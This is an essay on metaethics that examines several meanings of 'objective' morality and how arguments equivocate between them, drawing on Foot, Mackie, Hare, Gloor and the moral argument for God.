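People feel that morality binds them in a way that etiquette doesn't. Foot asked what this binding force could be. It isn't physical or psychological compulsion, and immoral people often escape any penalty. She suspected that it was only a feeling, produced by how strictly adults teach children morality. People can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving downward, and they can likewise feel that they simply *have to* keep a promise even if nothing but the feeling binds them.

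Foot did not think this undermined morality. People who care about the suffering of others will try to relieve it without first believing that they must. She observed that during the siege of Leningrad, the citizens were not struck by the thought that only their shared devotion to the city kept the Germans out, and that they might not have had it. The example is reassuring about people who are devoted to something, but Foot accepted that an amoral man, who lacks such devotion, may deny that he has any reason to do what morality demands.

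Foot's comparison shows that a rule can apply to someone without giving them a reason to follow it. To conclude that moral rules are like that, she needed a further assumption. In a later essay, quoted in the forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she said she had taken it for granted that "reasons had to be based on an agent's desires". In *Natural Goodness* she gave up that assumption and argued that recognising and acting on moral reasons is part of being rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she defended the objectivity of morality throughout her career. So in 1972 she must have meant something by "objective" that doesn't require moral rules to give everyone a reason.

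The word "reason" is ambiguous too. Finlay (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, describes how philosophers have kept changing their vocabulary in search of a word for the special force that morality seems to have. Foot had noticed that "ought" doesn't single out this force, since etiquette and games have oughts too. "Reason" looked more promising, but in 1979 Bernard Williams distinguished an ordinary use of the word, tied to what the person wants, from another that he thought was either "bluff" or not clearly expressed. Others now prefer to ask what *matters*. But keeping your queen matters for winning at chess, even if it doesn't matter whether you win. Finlay expects every replacement to have an everyday use of this kind. Two people who agree that an objective morality must give everyone reasons may therefore mean different things by "reasons".

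### The man who wants to eat a car

Bentham's Bulldog tries to show that everyone already believes in categorical reasons. One person wants to eat a car, knowing it will be painful and he won't enjoy any of it. Another wants to torture himself and gets no joy from it. A four-year-old wants a triangular cookie and is willing to accept great agony later to get it. All three know the relevant facts. If all reasons depend on what people want, the argument goes, none of them is being irrational, which is absurd.

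So there must be some things that people have reason to avoid no matter what they want, and their own suffering seems to be one. Moral reasons are supposed to follow easily from this. If you have a reason to prevent your own suffering even when you don't care about it, this must be because suffering is bad, and then you have a moral reason to prevent it.

The cases are less decisive than they look. Someone who thinks reasons depend on desires can agree that the child is making a mistake, because in a few years the child will desperately want the agony to stop, and already wants many other things that agony would ruin. The same is true of most people who might set out to eat a car. To rule out this explanation, we have to imagine someone who has no present or future desire that eating the car would frustrate, and who doesn't mind the pain even while it lasts. It is much harder to be confident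 about what that person has reason to do. Derek Parfit designed a cleaner case in 1984, about a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on Tuesdays. Most people find this irrational, although they might be projecting their own desires onto him.

The step from categorical reasons to morality also needs defending, because an egoist could hold that everyone has a categorical reason to avoid their own agony but none to prevent anyone else's. Nagel's example of the burn patient makes this egoist look callous and a little odd, but it doesn't show that the egoist is wrong.

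Some participants in the debate were not persuaded by the cases. One wrote that goals are just facts about people, and that calling one goal more rational than another is like calling one birthday more rational than another. On this view, a builder who wants a bridge to stand but ignores the engineering will end up without a bridge. The builder is ineffective but has not violated any requirement.

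### Wrong by a standard, or wrong full stop

In the comments on the same post, a realist argued that the goal of promoting happiness is intrinsically more warranted than the goal of promoting misery, just as some beliefs are better justified than others. A critic asked what standard this was relative to, and pointed out that chess has rules but nobody infers from them that there is One True Game.

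The critic accepted that moral questions have objective answers as long as they mention a standard. "Is this wrong according to utilitarianism?" has an answer that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, unlike "Is this wrong?" asked with no standard in mind. The critic said the second question can seem to have such an answer because most people share certain values so deeply that "if you want to avoid unnecessary suffering" goes without saying. When they condemn a concentration camp guard who follows the rules of his job, they are judging him by human welfare and not by those rules.

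The realist thought that this leaves out what people most want to know. Once the standard is part of the question, only logical and empirical questions remain, and the councillors already agree about those. If the critic is right, they have nothing left to disagree about, though they think they do. The realist wrote that "the most important disagreement of all" is over which standards are really warranted, and the critic replied, "Really warranted by what?"

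That question is fair, but it assumes that whatever is warranted must be warranted by some further standard, which the realist denies. The critic can explain much of moral argument. For example, to find out whether you would be better off attached to a machine that gave you pleasant illusions, you might have to work out what you would endorse after long reflection, which isn't trivial. The critic has more trouble explaining why the councillors keep arguing after they have made their standards explicit. The realist can explain this, but has admitted that there may be no way to persuade someone with different basic standards. Either the councillors are wrong to think there is something left to disagree about, or one of them is missing a fact and may never be able to learn it.

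### Standards of evidence

The realist also argued that anyone who gives up unconditional standards for action must give them up for belief too. The example was a puzzle about emeralds. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or if it is blue and not observed until later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. People who expect the pattern to continue could therefore expect the emeralds they find in 2031 to be green, or to be grue, which would make them blue. Expecting them to be green is surely more reasonable, but what makes it so?

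The critic first answered that belief has the built-in goal of representing the world accurately, so "you should expect green" is short for "you should expect green if you want accurate beliefs". Moral standards, the critic said, have no such goal.

This doesn't solve the puzzle, as the realist pointed out, because people who expect grue emeralds want accurate beliefs too. Even if every emerald found after 2030 turned out to be blue, it would still have been unreasonable in 2025 to expect that. So a shared goal isn't enough to make one way of reasoning from the evidence better than another, and the critic seems to need a standard of evidence that is simply correct.

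The critic conceded that this was "a highly effective reply" and accepted that what is "reasonable" to believe also depends on a goal, though one that almost everybody has. But the critic maintained that belief differs from morality because nobody can argue about anything, including realism, without relying on some standards of evidence and logic, while one can coherently describe a world of beings with quite different moral standards. That may show that people can't do without standards of evidence, but it doesn't show that any of them are objectively correct or help to choose between green and grue.

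The comparison is the best reply to Mackie, because facts about what we should believe, unlike facts about bachelors, do seem binding on people. But it is not a proof. Someone who finds all unconditional standards mysterious can reject both moral and epistemic ones, though they must then say that people who expect grue emeralds are making no mistake. It may also be possible to reject the moral standards and keep the epistemic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism says that tying reasons for action to a person's ends does not obviously commit one to doing the same for reasons for belief.

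### Having a reason and being moved by it

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and motivation is a state of mind that inclines a person to do it. People can have either without the other. A hiker who doesn't know that the bridge ahead has collapsed has a reason to turn back but no inclination to do so. A gambler may be strongly motivated to place a bet even though nothing counts in favour of it.

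The reason-giving reading is about what people have reason to do, so the existence of psychopaths, or of slaveholders who feel no guilt, is not enough to reject it. Their indifference shows that knowledge of right and wrong doesn't compel everyone, which is a problem for Plato's picture but not for Clarke's. Shafer-Landau holds that moral obligations bring reasons with them, and that a moral belief can motivate someone by itself but need not outweigh everything else they want. Philosophers still dispute whether a sincere moral judgement has to motivate at all, or only reliably does so in ordinary people. A commenter in another online discussion of realism observed that one can believe eating meat is bad without being motivated to stop.

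Another participant in that discussion cared only about motivation, because the practical question was whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would decide to behave well. Even if the reason-giving reading is true and moral truths give every thinking being a reason to be good, a machine might recognise that reason and still behave badly.

Many realists don't require that moral facts give everyone reasons, let alone motivation. Sayre-McCord's definition of realism mentions neither. Railton holds that there are facts about what would be best from an impartial point of view, and that anyone can reason about them objectively. But he thinks that what a particular person can rationally do depends on what that person wants. On this view, the merchant may know that the clinics are the right choice, make no mistake about anything, and still have no reason to vote for them.

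Mackie's sympathisers find this hard to accept as morality. If wrongness gives people no reason to avoid it, then "I know it's wrong, but that is nothing to me" is, in principle, acceptable to say. Railton foresaw the complaint that his view does not take morality seriously enough. One can reply that plenty of people do think this way and that the rest of us have laws and public disapproval to deal with them, but indifferent people can still say that they have made no mistake.

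### Which versions of realism would matter?

Lukas Gloor, a critic of moral realism, asks what difference each version of it would make to people's lives. Some versions would change only how we talk. If a theory of truth lets you call "slavery is wrong" true, you will describe your opposition to slavery differently but oppose it just as before. Gloor compares debates about the meaning of moral language to a debate about whether Noah was a man in the Bible's story, when the important question is whether there is a God.

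Gloor thinks two versions would matter. One is that there is a single compelling axiology, or theory of what is valuable. It would have to specify what is good for someone, which beings count, and what it means to be impartial among them, including whether it is good to create new people. Gloor would believe in such a theory if nearly everyone who thought about these questions under ideal conditions arrived at it. He finds Railton's view too vague because philosophers can spell out "an impartial point of view" in several ways that seem equally plausible.

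This kind of realism does not satisfy the reason-giving reading. People who want to do good could learn from it what doing good consists in, but it would give no reason to a merchant who doesn't want to do good. Gloor still thinks it is well worth knowing about, and he is surely right, since many people want to do good and aren't sure how.

The other version, irreducible normativity, is the strongest form of the reason-giving reading. On this view, some facts about what people have reason to do go beyond anything their own desires and ideals support, and nobody can explain these facts in other terms. Parfit held that we can't helpfully define the concept of a reason and have to convey it through examples. One of his examples was that everybody has a reason to want not to be in agony.

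Gloor doubts that the examples convey a definite concept. He invents "super-reasons", about which we know only that we ought to do whatever they favour. For all we know, you have a super-reason to clap your hands three times every Friday. There seems to be no point in caring about super-reasons, so irreducible reasons need some connection to things that we can recognise as worth doing. The defender then has three options:

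- **Leave it open which acts the reasons favour.** Irreducible reasons are then no better than super-reasons.
- **Confine them to self-evident principles**, such as not putting your hand in a blender for nothing. People already live by those, so believing in irreducible reasons would change little.
- **Extend them to disputed questions**, such as abortion. The defender then has to say what settles which side they favour, and examples won't do that. Two children who learned the word "game" from different examples may disagree about whether a new activity is a game, and no further fact makes one of them right.

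Gloor says a term can apply to new cases in a definite way if it has a theory behind it. Someone who knows a little chemistry and learns the formula H2O can tell that it covers snowflakes but not dry ice. Gloor concludes that a realist has to supply a moral theory, or at least a method that would lead to one, and can't consistently believe in objective moral truth while staying entirely open about its content.

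That last demand seems too strong, since the word "water" referred to something long before anyone had the formula. Gloor points out that his beginner in chemistry couldn't have told in advance whether the formula was useful or drawn at random. This is a reason to doubt that "irreducible reason" refers to anything, but it doesn't prove that it doesn't. Gloor says that he hasn't refuted every version and that Parfit's may escape his argument, because Parfit thought the leading moral theories were converging, like climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Stephen Darwall objected that Parfit's account made the desire to act for reasons look like a fascination with some extra metaphysical category. Parfit replied that Darwall would not say so if he had the same concept of a reason.

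Gloor also thinks we can do without irreducible reasons. Peter Singer argued that if you would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, you should also give money to save children overseas. The argument works on people who want to be the sort of person who saves the child, whatever they think about metaethics, but not on people who don't want to be. Gloor admits that some people's choices will outrage us even though they have made no error of reasoning. He finds this frustrating, but adds that telling such people they were objectively wrong has rarely accomplished anything. Defenders of categorical reasons can agree, since they claim that the slaveholder has a reason to stop, not that it will persuade him.

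## What happens when the term is left undefined?

People sometimes call moral truth objective without saying, or being ready to say, what would make the claim true or false. On the other readings so far, the claim could be false. For example, someone could be wrong to say that a slaveholder has a reason to stop, regardless of what he wants.

An argument with someone who leaves "objective" undefined tends to go in circles. The speaker says it is objectively true that slavery is wrong. A critic takes this to mean that everyone agrees slavery is wrong, and points out that slaveholders didn't. The speaker calls this a straw man. The critic then suggests that wrongness might be a substance scientists could detect, or that the universe might issue orders. The speaker finds both ideas absurd. When the critic asks what the claim does mean, the speaker answers that slavery is *objectively* wrong and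 that everyone knows what that means.

Each of these replies may be honest, but together they make the claim impossible to refute, because the speaker disowns every meaning that a critic refutes. For the same reason, the claim conveys very little. Someone who accepts it learns only that the speaker condemns slavery, which they could have learned from "slavery is wrong." They don't learn whether a society that approves of slavery is mistaken, whether evidence about suffering matters, or whether an indifferent slaveholder has a reason to stop.

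In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism, Richard Joyce imagines a believer in phlogiston who hears about oxygen and says he was right, because he had been talking about oxygen all along under another name. Chemists remind him that burning is supposed to release phlogiston, whereas oxygen comes from the air and combines with whatever is burning. He admits to some false beliefs about the stuff but insists that he meant oxygen. Joyce finds this unacceptable because anyone who gives up the idea that burning releases phlogiston has stopped talking about phlogiston. And if no discovery about burning could have proved the man wrong, he wasn't telling the chemists anything about burning.

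### When the complaint of a straw man is fair

Philosophical Vegan's *Minimal Moral Realism*, an unfinished wiki page, is mostly a list of views it rejects. It denies that an objective "ought" exists somewhere in the universe, that good and bad are properties independent of minds, and that "do not murder" holds in all circumstances. It compares critics who ask why anyone *must* be moral to creationists who ask evolutionary biologists to explain the Big Bang, which is a real question but not one about evolution.

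Much of this is fair. Railton and Sayre-McCord also count as realists without holding that moral facts give everyone a reason to act, so an argument against such reasons does not refute their views. The writers also claim that giving Bob chocolate has positive moral value if he wants it and negative value if he doesn't, perhaps because he is allergic or on a diet, and that other people's opinions make no difference. This claim is definite enough that a strict parent might reject it, on the grounds that sweets are bad for Bob whatever he wants.

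It is harder to find out why this is the right way to assign moral value. The writers call something good when it accords with the correct moral theory, which they say they reach by deduction and a process of elimination. They compare this to arithmetic, where 2 + 2 = 4 whatever anyone feels. But people who do arithmetic start from the same rules, and the councillors arguing over the port and the clinics do not. If elimination ruled out neither councillor's theory, would there be two correct theories or none?

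The writers say that they make claims only from within axioms people already accept, and that critics who expect more have misunderstood them. But a critic who asks what makes one set of moral axioms correct isn't attributing any view to the writers. "Straw man" is a good reply to someone who has misstated their view, but it doesn't answer a question about that view or give anyone a reason to agree with it.

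### Refuting the weakest version

Critics can also refute only the meaning that is easiest to refute, then declare that there is no objective morality. On his website Meaningness, David Chapman finds this mistake in people who say that nothing has objective meaning. They are right if "objective" means that minds are not involved in any way, but wrong if it means that a broad community has considered the matter carefully, attended to the evidence and set aside its biases as far as possible. Chapman thinks the denial seems plausible only because people switch between the two senses without admitting it.

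A writer on an internet forum once defined "strong moral realism" as the thesis that, given enough computing power and scientific knowledge, nearly all beings would agree on what the universe ought to be like and help to bring it about. This is much like the first of Wei Dai's six possibilities. The thesis could be false, and most people on the forum think it is, because they expect that an intelligent being could have almost any goal. But the writer also noted that most philosophers who call themselves realists mean something much weaker. An intelligent machine that cared only about paperclips would refute the strong thesis, but slavery could still be wrong regardless of what anyone thought of it.

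People who deny objective moral truth have the same complaint about their opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the opposition to anti-realism comes from people who assume that its "silliest, crudest, or most pernicious version" represents all the others. In his 1992 lecture *Objective Prescriptions*, Hare said he got "extremely cross" when people called him a non-cognitivist. He thought that moral statements can be true or false and that we can know which they are. He may not have been entitled to think so, but a critic who shows that moral statements can be true has not yet disagreed with him.

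### Hare's verdict

Perhaps speakers can't explain what they mean by "objective" because nobody can. Hare complained that philosophers had never given "objective" and "subjective" a clear meaning, and that the terms had "frustrated all serious discussion of the subject". Rawlette quotes the remark in a book, and the blog post *Objectivity vs Subjectivity* repeats it. In the 1992 lecture Hare added that he had been unable to discover what view moral realism is.

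Hare thought that the most common mistake was to take "objective" to mean "factual". People hope that if moral statements described the world as statements about colour and shape do, moral doubts would end. He objected that a bare fact doesn't determine what anyone should do. When the mistress of a house says "The stairs are dirty", the cleaner cleans them, but only because of a standing order to clean dirty stairs. If "slavery is wrong" merely stated a fact, a slaveholder could agree with it and still see no reason to give up slavery.

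Hare also doubted that moral facts would settle any dispute. Suppose a country can increase its total wealth or divide its wealth equally, but not both. People in one society have grown up thinking it obvious that growth should come first, and people in another think the same of equality. If both societies discover the moral facts by consulting their convictions, they will discover different facts. If they look instead at how people use the word "right", they will find that it means different things in the two societies. Hare said that both ways of looking for objective moral facts lead to relativism.

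These are good objections to anyone who thinks the word "factual" is enough to explain "objective", but they don't show that nobody could explain it better. A believer in categorical reasons denies that facts about what is wrong are bare facts of the kind Hare has in mind, and a realist can say that one of the two societies is mistaken. Rawlette quoted Hare's complaint and then used "judgment-independent" instead, which is clear enough for people to argue about whether pain is bad in that way. Hare also presumed that objections to his views rested on confusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*.

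Hare also imagined two worlds, one with objective values built into it and one from which they have vanished, in which people go on caring about exactly the same things. He thought there was no difference between the two worlds. Mackie, who didn't believe in objective values either, thought there was, because in the first world something backs up and validates people's concerns and in the second nothing does. Mackie's answer makes it clearer what he was denying, though a critic could still ask what "validates" means.

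### Rosen's argument

Gideon Rosen reached a similar verdict in 1994 about the distinction between objective and non-objective subjects, concluding that there is "ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss". Philosophers have vivid images for the distinction. Michael Dummett, for example, compared inquiry into objective matters to astronomy or exploration, and inquiry into non-objective matters to sculpture or imaginative writing. Rosen looked for a principle behind these images and thought that every attempt to state one failed.

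Joyce reconstructs the argument with a nugget of gold, whose price depends on us just as a diamond's does. An anthropologist from another world who wanted to know what the nugget is worth would study how people behave, and she might get the answer wrong at first. To her, the price is a fact about the world like any other, even though it is a fact about people's minds. So if "objective" means "there to be discovered", prices are objective too.

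Joyce (2007) replies in *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* that Rosen has not shown that a fact's dependence on minds is unimportant just because people can discover the fact. People can discover who invented the pavlova, but somebody did invent it, whereas nobody invented the chemical composition of Jupiter. So there is still a difference between facts that people only discover and facts that they also create, even if some philosophers find it dull.

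Dasgupta traces Rosen's pessimism to the view that we are part of nature. The contrast between mind and world seemed profound when philosophers thought the mind was outside nature. If we are only bodies with brains, the contrast is between two parts of the natural world, and Rosen thinks it loses its significance. Dasgupta replies that this "goes too far", because the division between thinkers and the rest of the world might still be real and not just one we happen to draw. But he also argues that objectivity would require basic facts about which concepts are the *right* ones for describing the world, and he doesn't believe there are any such facts. He therefore denies that anything is objective, but unlike Rosen he can explain what that denial means.

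For morality, the nugget example helps the realist more than it helps Rosen. If the wrongness of slavery were like the nugget's price, it would disappear once the right people changed their minds. Most people can understand that possibility, and many are sure that the wrongness of slavery is not like that. They may be wrong, but their claim has content, whether or not it is a deep thesis in metaphysics. Rosen's argument also doesn't affect the other readings. Whether one standard is correct for everyone, or whether the slaveholder has a reason to stop, doesn't depend on finding a sharp line between mind and world.

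### Good reasons for not giving a definition

A speaker who won't define a term may be dodging the question, or the concept may be primitive, meaning that nobody can explain it in simpler terms. Definitions have to stop somewhere, and Moore concluded from his open question argument that "good" can't be defined. He compared it to "yellow", which you can't explain to someone who has never seen the colour.

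Moore left "good" undefined but still made definite claims about what is good. In *Principia Ethica*, he asked readers to imagine a beautiful world and a hideous one that no one would ever see, and he held that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. He took this view back in a later book. So people can argue about a primitive concept and lose the argument. But the term Moore left undefined was "good", not "objective". If someone says that slavery is *objectively* wrong and a critic asks what "objectively" adds, replying that wrongness is indefinable doesn't answer the question.

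Another reason is that people use most words well without definitions. Hare compares ordinary speakers to the centipede, which walks without trouble until someone asks how it does it. The point came up in the online discussion where a commenter said that one can believe eating meat is bad without being motivated to stop. Another participant said they couldn't tell what the commenter meant by "good", and guessed that people call someone good when they want that person on their team. The commenter rejected this because people can wonder whether eating meat is bad, and they don't seem to be wondering about their own feelings. The commenter offered no other definition and said that none was needed. You can tell that it is bad to eat Bob's lunch without defining "bad", just as you can answer "Do you know where I left my keys?" without defining knowledge. Anyone proposing a definition would have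 to check it against how people already use the word.

That is right about lunch, but it works less well when competent speakers disagree about how to apply the word. A third participant gave "rational" as an example. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that addicts who say they want to quit but keep buying drugs are acting rationally, because their behaviour reveals what they really want. Most people would disagree, and knowing how to use the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right. "Objective" is at least as hard to apply. People who understand the word disagree about whether fashion is objective, and about whether duties that depend on God's commands are. So the centipede comparison is a good defence for someone who says that slavery is wrong, but not for someone who says that it is objectively wrong.

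Foster and Schroeder argue more convincingly that nobody needs a *final* definition. People in a conversation share many assumptions, and their definitions only have to work when those assumptions hold. Most definitions of moral realism mention moral properties, which makes them useless to nominalists, who believe there are no properties. This does no harm until a nominalist joins the conversation, and a definition that allowed for nominalism would only be harder to think about. Two people can even have different definitions in mind without misunderstanding each other, as long as the definitions give the same result whenever their shared assumptions hold.

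People also leave questions open because they have never thought of them. Someone who has never imagined a spork doesn't need to decide whether it is a fork or a spoon. Philosophers could once define realism by contrasting it with non-cognitivism and subjectivism. After Mackie presented his error theory in his 1977 book, they had to add that some moral claims are true. A philosopher who left this out in 1970 wasn't being evasive. More careful wording wouldn't have helped for long, because people can come to dispute the meaning of any words. Foster and Schroeder therefore think a final definition is impossible as well as unnecessary.

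None of this excuses someone who never defines the term. Foster and Schroeder think people should refine a definition when they can't go on talking without it. A discussion has reached that point once a critic has tried several meanings and the speaker has rejected them all.

### A test for evasion

Moore, the commenter and the philosophers whom Foster and Schroeder defend all lack a final definition, but they can discuss particular cases. This suggests that we can distinguish them from someone who is being evasive by asking whether the speaker will say what the claim rules out and accept some case as counting against it.

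*Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a defence of moral realism, passes this test easily. It holds that torturing infants for fun would be wrong "even if everyone disagreed". That rules out any theory on which universal approval would make torture acceptable, and a good argument for such a theory would count against the claim. The commenter in the online discussion also passed, after some pressing. When asked what one should expect to observe if something is good, the commenter said that it would tend to increase general welfare, for instance by making people happier or more able to do what they want. The critic, still not satisfied, asked why anyone should care about acts that fit this description, but the two could now see that they were arguing about reasons.

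The case can be unobservable or even impossible. If 7,497 is not prime, it couldn't have been, yet a mathematician can say what sort of calculation would show that it was. Likewise, a realist may think that slavery could not have been right and still say what would give them reason to abandon the claim that its wrongness is objective. One such reason might be proof that moral beliefs would be the same whatever the moral truth was. Someone who says that no argument could count against the claim no longer treats it as something that could be mistaken.

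Changing one's answer is also acceptable. If Rea learned that his definition of realism lets in Finlay's theory, he could add a condition to exclude it. His claim would then rule out more than before, whereas the speaker who keeps saying "that's not what I meant" never rules out anything new.

The same test applies to critics. Error theorists sometimes say that morality would require the universe to take sides, or demands "as real as trees", and Joyce's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism acknowledges that they may be unable to explain what troubles them more clearly. Joyce suggests that this may be because morality really is mysterious, which is possible, but a realist could say the same about objectivity. Mackie was more specific. He allowed that if there were a God, there could be objective prescriptions of a kind. He thought there was no God, so a believer would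 know to argue with him about whether God exists.

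## Which meanings imply which, and how do arguments go wrong by switching?

People who define "objective" can still go wrong by assuming that one meaning implies the others. The table covers five meanings and leaves out the undefined use, because nothing follows from it. Each row starts with a moral claim that is objective under one meaning, and the cells show whether it must also be objective under the others.

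| If a claim is objective on this reading, is it also… | Universal? | Group-relative? | Stance-independent? | Consequence? | Reason-giving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | – | No. The one correct standard may be no society's code. | No. An attitude that all humans share may be what makes the claim true. | No. The standard may forbid even harmless lies. | No. A rule can apply to people who have no reason to follow it, as etiquette does. |
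| **Group-relative** | No. Ana's society forbids polygamy and Ben's permits it. | – | No. The code would change if enough members changed their minds. | No. A code may forbid a food that harms nobody. | No. A dissident may want nothing that obedience would bring. |
| **Stance-independent** | No. Human nature may set one standard and the nature of another species a different one. | No. Slavery may be wrong where the code permits it. | – | No. It may be wrong to break a promise to a dead man, though nobody is worse off. | No. Railton's merchant can know that the clinics are right and have no reason to vote for them. |
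| **Consequence** | No. Total well-being may be the right measure in one society and the welfare of the worst off in another. | No. An act may increase suffering though no code mentions it. | Usually. The exception is an effect that is itself an attitude to the act, such as public outrage. | – | No. An act may increase suffering, and the person doing it may not care. |
| **Reason-giving** | No. Members of Ana's society may have a reason to avoid polygamy whatever they want, and members of Ben's may have none. | No. A slaveholder may have a reason to stop though his society's code permits slavery. | No. God's commands might give people reasons whatever they want. | No. People may have a reason to keep promises to the dead, whatever they want and whatever the effects. |  – |

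In nineteen of the twenty cases, one reading does not imply the other. This is easy to overlook because some views satisfy several readings at once. A utilitarian who thinks that everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, whatever they want or believe, can accept every reading except the group-relative one. The group-relative and stance-independent readings exclude each other if a code holds because people accept it. The claim "our society forbids this, whatever you think" does not support "this is wrong whatever anyone thinks".

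Universality and stance-independence are the two meanings people most often confuse. If slavery were wrong because every human being disapproves of it, there would be one standard for all humans, but it would disappear if the disapproval did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism* gives a starker example, in which "good" means "Caesar approves of it". The same things would then be good no matter who was speaking, but only because of Caesar's attitude. The entry also gives an example of the reverse. John is tall for a man but short for a professional basketball player, so tallness is relative, yet nobody's opinion makes him tall.

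Morality could be relative to a species' nature in the way that tallness is relative. A commenter on Barry's blog post *If there is no Objective Moral Truth...* asked whether the Golden Rule would exist in a world of sapient crocodiles or hive insects. If a good life for a creature depends on its nature, humans might need to return favours while solitary crocodiles might not, whatever either species thought.

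"Universal" can also describe who a rule applies to rather than what makes it correct. In the podcast interview *Mapping metaethics* (Greenberg and Bush, 2023), the psychology researcher Lance Bush points out that a relativist can endorse a rule for everyone. For example, "By my standards, nobody should keep slaves" applies to everyone, but the speaker's own standards make it true.

"This act increases suffering" can be true whatever anyone thinks of the act. A doctor could prove to a planter that his slaves are suffering, and the planter could accept the proof without caring. People who believe in categorical reasons think he still has a reason to free them, but they need an argument for that beyond the doctor's evidence.

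### Equivocation

An equivocation is an argument that looks valid only because a word changes its meaning between steps. Humean Being, in *Objectivity as equivocating fulcrum*, takes apart one that turns on the word "objective":

1. Everyone has interests and preconceptions, so nobody is objective.
2. So objectivity is impossible.
3. So there are no objective truths.

The first line is about people, and it is true if "objective" means perfectly free of bias. The last line is about facts. The middle line could be about either, so a reader may not notice the change in meaning. Humean Being replies that a biased person can still know that they have hands. Perfection is also a misleading standard, since a table can be flat enough to eat from without being perfectly flat, and a person can be unbiased enough to find something out.

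To detect a switch like this, one can keep a single meaning throughout the argument and check whether every premise is still believable.

### The moral argument for God's existence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* gives a template for these arguments: there are objective moral facts, God best explains them, so God probably exists. The entry keeps "objective moral facts" vague on purpose, so that the template covers many versions. Anyone who actually gives the argument has to be more definite. Craig, in *Can We Be Good Without God?*, a lecture to students, defends a version that we can set out like this:

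1. If God does not exist, there are no objective moral values or duties.
2. There are objective moral values and duties.
3. So God exists.

Craig calls an act objectively wrong if it is wrong regardless of what we think. He says the Holocaust would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed or exterminated everyone who disagreed. Most people accept this, which makes the second premise seem obvious.

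Craig's case for the first premise is largely about a different issue, which is whether morality has authority over people who would rather ignore it. He asks who or what imposes duties on us if there is no divine lawgiver, and points out that a lion that kills a zebra does not murder it. He also asks why people should sacrifice their own interests if nobody will hold them to account after death. He combines the two issues when he says that without God morality would be "wholly subjective and non-binding".

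*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* uses the same imagined Nazi victory to show that Sam Harris's theory is objective. If morality is about well-being, torturing Jews would have been wrong however many people approved of it, because their approval would not have made it harmless. So a theory that doesn't mention God can satisfy Craig's definition.

| Meaning kept throughout | "If there is no God, there are no objective moral truths" | "There are objective moral truths" |
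|---|---|---|
| Group-relative | Hard to believe, since people could have moral codes without God | Easy to accept |
| Stance-independent | Doubtful, since facts about suffering do not seem to need God | Obvious to many people |
| Reason-giving | More plausible, and Mackie thought God could make a difference here | Disputed by Railton, and by Foot in 1972 |

The Critical Thinking Academy's *The Moral Argument is not a "Slam Dunk"* (2026) describes how this switch happens in debate. People agree that morality is objective because they don't think it is a matter of personal preference. But when someone suggests that moral feelings evolved because they helped humans cooperate, defenders of the moral argument reply that this wouldn't make morality *truly* objective, and by "objective" they now mean that it transcends humanity. The essay compares morality with language, which is universal among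 humans but doesn't require a transcendent realm of linguistic truths. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring too much from a universal human trait. However, that humans evolved to disapprove of cruelty is a fact about humans, and it doesn't by itself make cruelty wrong.

A defender's best option is to use the reason-giving reading throughout. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry starts from the idea that anyone who makes a promise has an obligation to keep it, whatever their goals. Robert Adams's theory of obligation then supports the first premise. Someone who makes a mistake in logic may feel silly but has no reason to feel guilty, whereas someone who violates an obligation deserves blame. Adams explains the difference by treating obligations as demands that arise within social relationships. Because some societies make evil demands, not every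 human relationship has the authority to create a *moral* obligation, but a relationship with a good and loving God would.

This is a serious argument, but thinking the Holocaust would have been wrong whatever anyone thought is no longer enough to commit someone to its second premise. The Piety That Lies Between, a blog by a philosopher who believes in God, adds that someone convinced that objective morality requires God may give up objective morality instead of accepting God. The philosopher thinks a defender would also have to show that the theistic account is better than naturalist and constructivist ones, and has not yet found a convincing version of the argument.

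The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that some non-believers accept the first premise and others accept the second. This supports the argument only if both groups mean the same thing by "objective". If Mackie accepts the first premise about objective prescriptions and Boyd accepts the second about stance-independent truths, they are not supporting the same argument. Parfit offers better support for the second premise, because he believed in categorical reasons but did not think they depended on God.

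### "Without objective moral truth you cannot say cruelty is bad"

Barry had written that he didn't believe in objective moral truth, partly because so many believers in it had acted in ways that seemed to him unkind and unjust. A reader found this self-contradictory. How could he know that it is bad to be unkind? The implied argument is:

1. There is no objective moral truth, as you say.
2. If there is no objective moral truth, nothing is bad.
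3. So you cannot say that cruelty is bad.

Barry explained that he denies that there is a morality outside human minds that is true in the way it is true that the moon orbits the earth. So he accepts the first premise on the stance-independent reading. The second premise is plausible if "no objective moral truth" means that no moral claim is true in any sense, as error theorists think, but Barry hadn't said that. On the stance-independent reading, relativists and constructivists would reject the second premise, because they think that cruelty can be bad and that its badness depends on attitudes. Barry compares his opinion that cruelty is bad with his opinion that *Peanuts* is a better comic strip than *Hi & Lois*, and he is willing to argue for both.

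The reader could repair the argument by drawing a weaker conclusion. If there is no stance-independent moral truth, Barry cannot say that people who approve of cruelty are wrong about a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks. That follows, but Barry already accepts it, so it becomes an objection only if something in his behaviour makes no sense without such facts. Another participant suggested that his reliance on evidence and careful argument was an example. Barry answered that one can value those for other reasons, such as a preference for treating people as one would like to be treated.

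Barry had said that a great deal of thought and experience informed his opinion, and a commenter then asked what that thought and experience were about. Barry could say they were about what cruelty does to people and how much he minds it, much as a critic thinks about comics. But if he believes his thinking has brought him closer to the right answer, and not just to a more settled one, he needs to explain what makes that answer right.

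Barry himself switches between two meanings of "opinion" at the end of the post. He says believers in objective moral truth can't demonstrate it to a sceptic, so their belief is "just another opinion". Here "opinion" means a belief that nobody has proved, but when he was discussing comics it meant a judgement that could not be objectively true. The belief that there is life on a distant planet is unproved, but it could be objectively true.

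### "Morality is not objective, so we must tolerate other codes"

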